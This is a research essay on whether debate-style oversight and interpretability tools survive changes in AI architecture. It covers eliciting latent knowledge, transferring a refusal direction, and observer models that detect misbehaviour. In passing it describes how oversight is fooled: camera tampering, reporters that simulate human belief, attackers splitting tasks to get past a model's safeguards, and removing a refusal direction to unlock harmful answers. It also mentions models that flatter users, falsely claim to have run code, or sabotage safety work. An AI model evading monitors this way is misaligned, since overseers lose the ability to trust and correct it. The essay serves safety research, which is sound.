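All this may exaggerate the break with current AI. A successor could contain a language model or grow out of one, and would then keep much of what the protocols need. Silver and Sutton say that an agent could use a language model's computations to choose actions while planning, or to evaluate their consequences. World Labs' *Atlas*, a world model released in September 2026, was pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. It generates pictures and video directly, so it wouldn't need a separate decoder to show what it predicts, though this doesn't mean it could argue in prose. Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence is also compatible with using one as a component.

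Companies have a commercial reason to build such hybrids, since people will want to give household robots orders in words. A robot might use a language model to choose the large steps and a planner to move its arms. The language model could debate from the first day, and the resident could read its arguments. Developers could keep the language model's weights fixed while the planner kept learning about the house.

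How much this helps depends on which part makes the decisions. If the language model decides that the dish should go in the sink, a debate can examine the actual choice, and training on the verdict can change it. If the planner decides and the language model only describes the plan, the model's stated reasons could be unrelated to the planner's choice. Training the model on the verdict would then improve the description without changing the planner.

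Even a well-trained language model may not make the whole system safe. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) cites a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers gave Claude their work as small, innocent-looking tasks, without the context. A planner could do something similar by accident. It might ask the language model, in separate requests, for permission to open a window, move a chair beneath it and put the cat's toy on the sill. Each action is harmless alone, but together they put the cat at risk. The language model would need to see the whole plan to detect the risk. The post also suggests, as a reason for optimism, that coordinating a large task may itself require a model with a broad view of it.

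Ineffable Intelligence is trying to build a system without pretraining, rather than the hybrid. If it succeeds, the developers will have to give the system some way to communicate with a judge before they can train it by debate.

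## Oversight protocols and interpretability as preparation for new architectures

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by recording its activations and trying to work out what they represent and cause. In many chat models, for example, a single direction in the activations controls refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

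There is evidence that interpretability tools can carry over to new architectures and that oversight protocols need them. Both points weaken the case for investing in protocols instead of interpretability. A developer who expects a new kind of AI might prefer protocols because they use only the model's outputs, whereas a tool fitted to one network's internals may be useless on the next.

### Principles that outlast a paradigm

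John Wentworth, who studies mathematical models of abstraction, was pessimistic about interpretability in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*. He wrote that Chris Olah's team had done impressive work on image networks but restarted from "roughly square zero" when the field moved to Transformers, and he expected the next shift to put them back there.

Wentworth advised looking for ideas simple and general enough to survive such a shift. In 1918, Emmy Noether proved that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same everywhere, for example, momentum is conserved. The principle carried over to quantum mechanics even though her proof applied only to classical physics, and principles like it helped physicists find the new theory by narrowing the search. For AI, Wentworth suggested that an idea should at least work on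 both image and text models, and on both convolutional networks and Transformers.

Wentworth had seen something similar at start-ups, where most code was replaced within a year but knowledge about users tended to last. In oversight, knowledge about human judges is like that knowledge about users, while the word limits that Kenton and colleagues tuned for one pair of Gemini models are more like the code. Protocols can therefore also fail Wentworth's test if researchers tune them too closely to current models.

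Sparsity may be a principle of interpretability that survives a change of architecture. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. When a model reads a recipe, features for cooking might be active while features for tax law are not. Sparsity need not be limited to language models, because any system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for a given task. A few active parts are also easier for people to follow than thousands, but that doesn't make sparsity likely in a new system.

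Research on chains of thought has the worst prospects, because a system that doesn't write out its reasoning leaves nothing to read, though some of the reasoning may be recoverable. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two models that reason in internal states. On logic problems, the models could almost always reach the same answers without that reasoning. Where they did need it, the researchers decoded the expected steps in up to 65% to 93% of correctly answered cases. When the researchers did not know the expected steps beforehand, they could find a verified line of reasoning for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones, where an overseer would most want to read the reasoning.

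### Whether different networks represent things alike

Interpretability tools would carry over to new architectures most easily if different systems represented the world in similar ways. Researchers could then translate an unfamiliar system's activations into those of a language model and read them with existing tools.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have developed interpretability methods mostly on Transformers that generate text. Mamba, a different architecture, compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most features were similar in Mamba and a Transformer, and that both continued repeated patterns in much the same way. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic difference, though some Mamba features mixed unrelated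 oddities of syntax. Both studies compared language models, so they cover only a mild change of architecture.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved tools directly between models. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and carried a tool such as the refusal direction through the map. They then measured

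recovery = (carried tool − no tool) / (target's own tool − no tool)

where each term is the size of the effect. Suppose a model normally refuses no harmless requests. With its own refusal direction added it refuses 50% of them, and with the carried direction 27%. The recovery is 27/50, or 54%.

That was also the average recovery when Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map on ordinary questions. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%, so the carried direction worked as well as the model's own. A map fitted only on school mathematics recovered 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%. The data used to fit a map therefore has to cover the kind of situation in which the tool will be used, and Armstrong and colleagues think this explains why some earlier maps failed.

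Their 11 models were all Transformers trained on text. To transfer a tool to a robot that doesn't process text, a developer would need matching inputs for the two systems, such as a video clip and a written description of it. The inputs would also have to cover the behaviour of interest, which is difficult for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

Hopes for such maps often rest on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the evidence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that a model's size can inflate its similarity scores. After a correction for this, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared from measures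 of overall similarity, but it remained in measures of whether two models place the same items close together. For example, two models might agree that a cup is most like a mug but disagree on how similar a cup and a mug are.

Some of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture, and a change of architecture would remove that part. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the score is one of the overall measures that needed correcting.

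*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence also fits a weaker claim, that learning from a lot of data leads models to organise information in similar, useful ways. If the weaker claim is true, interpretability tools could still be carried from one system to another, but only for concepts useful to both.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested systems closer to a proposed successor. They trained world models on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze, using different image networks to process the camera images. The predictor, the part that predicts what will happen next, was always the same kind of Transformer. When the image networks were Transformers too, the predictors generally became more alike during training. For several pairs, the researchers could join layers from two predictors with a small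 adapter, and the combined model still planned well.

The predictor with a convolutional image network still had different internal states from the others. It also planned poorly on some tasks, pushing an object into place 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the rest, so weak vision may explain part of the difference in internal states. Still, changing one component left those states noticeably different, and a successor architecture might change every component.

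### What a judge who sees only outputs can miss

Suppose a judge rewards a system for writing original stories, and the system copies an obscure story that the judge has never read. Even a cleverer judge might be fooled, because only the system knows where the story came from. Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. One possible solution is to let the overseer see the system's thought processes. LessWrong's page on *informed oversight* points out that the overseer would then have to understand something about the system's "mental architecture", and that a more generic solution would be better.

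Debate is a more general solution, because a second copy of the system also has information about where the story came from and can win by identifying the source. But it still has to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic was slow to learn how to present its information convincingly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge was too hard to persuade.

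Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery that people can't follow. A learned predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. One series of actions keeps a thief out, while another lets the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one. The two videos look the same, so people rate them equally. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict what the camera would show.

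Developers could try attaching a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would pass this training: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

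| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The training examples are all like the first two rows. If people mislabel even a few of them, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes.

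### Why better assistants may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues considered whether debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would solve this. They assumed for the sake of argument that these protocols work and produce assistants that do science and explain the results honestly. With such help, people could recognise subtler tampering and label harder examples.

The remaining problem is that ordinary training may build up knowledge with fewer resources than any process of explanation would need. Christiano and colleagues compare a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way, and think the second might take far more resources to train. In that case, the vault system could discover a way to corrupt the camera's memory using physics that no assistant could explain with the same resources. The assistants would find nothing wrong,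 and a reporter that had learned to simulate a person helped by such assistants would answer that the diamond was safe.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible system on which it fails, and they don't claim any existing system works this way. Debate may be good enough for a system whose important knowledge can be explained with reasonable effort. The argument is more worrying for proposed planners with learned world models, because they have nearly the same parts as the vault system.

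Both reporters behave identically in training, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that using "information beyond the behavior seems necessary". They looked for structural differences between them that training could penalise. For example, a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so developers could penalise complicated reporters. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, translating its states into the concept "diamond" could be more complicated than simulating a person.

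The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses other researchers' proposals to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator relies mainly on the video. A human simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

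The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that does not need a translation. Developers would find out why the diamond normally appears on camera when there has been no tampering. For each new plan, they would check whether it appears for the same reason. If the camera is instead showing a picture of the diamond, the check fails, and people can reject the plan without knowing what the thief did.

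None of this work is specific to Transformers. The 2021 report uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, as its main test case because it is easy to reason about. Research on model internals can therefore be as general as a theorem about debate, although the report gives a counterexample to every structural penalty it considers.

### Observers that share the model's computation

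The original debate proposal suggested letting debaters read each other's activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a related idea by adding a new role, the observer, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and has access to the same computation, but its training rewards it only for accurate answers about what the assistant did or would do. The researchers checked its answers against the assistant's actual behaviour. In one exercise, the observer had to predict how the assistant would respond if part of a prompt changed.

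They then tested it on misbehaviour it had not been trained to detect, such as changing a moral judgement to please the user or falsely claiming to have run code. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Who answers the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer sharing the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
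| Assistant, after similar training in the first person | 0.877 |
| Assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, trained to answer from activations | 0.796 |
| Assistant, with no extra training | 0.776 |
| Two outside models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers take the last row as evidence that sharing the weights matters. But those two models also scored far below the outside model without such training in the fourth row, so the choice of models may explain part of the gap. The observer also lost its lead when the methods could reason before answering, scoring 0.823, about the same as the outside model.

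The observer learns from the assistant's behaviour rather than from people's opinions of it, which removes one incentive to simulate a human judge. But this works only for questions whose answers can be checked against the assistant's behaviour. This training could not teach an observer to report that a diamond has been stolen when every camera still shows it in place, because nobody would have the right answer to train on.

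The method does not require a description of the network's internals, so developers could try it on any system that learns from reward and can answer questions in words. The judge in a debate could question each debater's observer, though the experiment did not test this. Rewarding a debater for a favourable report from its observer would be risky, because the two share weights and training could change the report instead of the behaviour.

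Outside decoders, which turn a model's activations into words, might still be useful for designs that reveal less in text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a language model that refines its text in repeated passes, and suggests that such decoders may be useful once simpler tools stop working. *Latent Debate* (2025) reads a single model's internal signals as arguments for and against a yes-or-no answer. It explains the model's decision and, despite its name, does not train debaters on a judge's verdict.

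### Help from existing language models

Alignment research on language models can also help indirectly, because developers will probably use language models to build whatever comes next. Coding assistants could rerun old safety experiments on the new system, though a test that reliably detects flattery in language models might have no predictive value for another kind of AI. Trusted language models could monitor the new system's actions as well as judge its debates.

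All this depends on the language models being trustworthy. A badly misaligned one could sabotage the safety work or steer the successor towards its own goals. Even a well-aligned one could produce safety research that looks convincing but fails on the new architecture. Reviewers would then have to judge work they can't easily check, which is the problem oversight protocols were designed for.

Researchers disagree about how much research to delegate to AI systems. Some think people must understand for themselves which methods will generalise, because otherwise they can't recognise research that only looks good. Others think that once AI systems are better than people at this work, people can use other evidence, such as the quality of the systems' judgement elsewhere, to decide whether to trust them. The second view relies more on current oversight methods, because they would have to support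 that decision.

The same help could also speed up capabilities research, because a language model that does careful, honest research for its developers is more useful for designing a new architecture. Better alignment could therefore lead to the successor sooner. Most alignment research carries this risk, so the risk is little reason to prefer protocols to interpretability or the reverse.

### What each would lose

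Oversight protocols and interpretability lose different things depending on how much AI systems change. A small change would be a new network design pretrained on text. A medium change would be a neural network that learns mainly from video or from its own experience. A complete change would be a system that is not a trained network, such as a large hand-written program.

| Change | Oversight protocols | Interpretability |
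|---|---|---|
| Small | Keep their rules and most results; settings such as word limits need retuning | Keeps its methods; developers must refit individual tools or carry them over with a map |
| Medium | Keep their rules; need a way for the judge to understand the system, and new experiments | Probably keeps general methods such as sparse decomposition; carries specific tools only for shared concepts |
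| Complete | Lose training on verdicts; keep the theorems and what researchers know about judges | Loses nearly all its tools; keeps the problem of finding out what the system knows |

Protocols survive better in the first two rows of the table because their rules stay the same, but a developer would still have to gather much of the evidence for their effectiveness again. After a complete change of architecture, people could still use debate to examine the system's answers. Interpretability might also be less necessary then, if the new system's rules were written in a form people could read.

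Failures would also be easier to notice with interpretability tools than with debate. If a tool doesn't suit a new network, it does badly on labelled examples, and the developer knows to rebuild it. A debate would keep producing verdicts after the change, and a judge misled by an unfamiliar kind of argument could be as confident as a judge persuaded by a good one. A developer who relied mainly on protocols would therefore still have reason to fund some interpretability work as an independent check on the verdicts.
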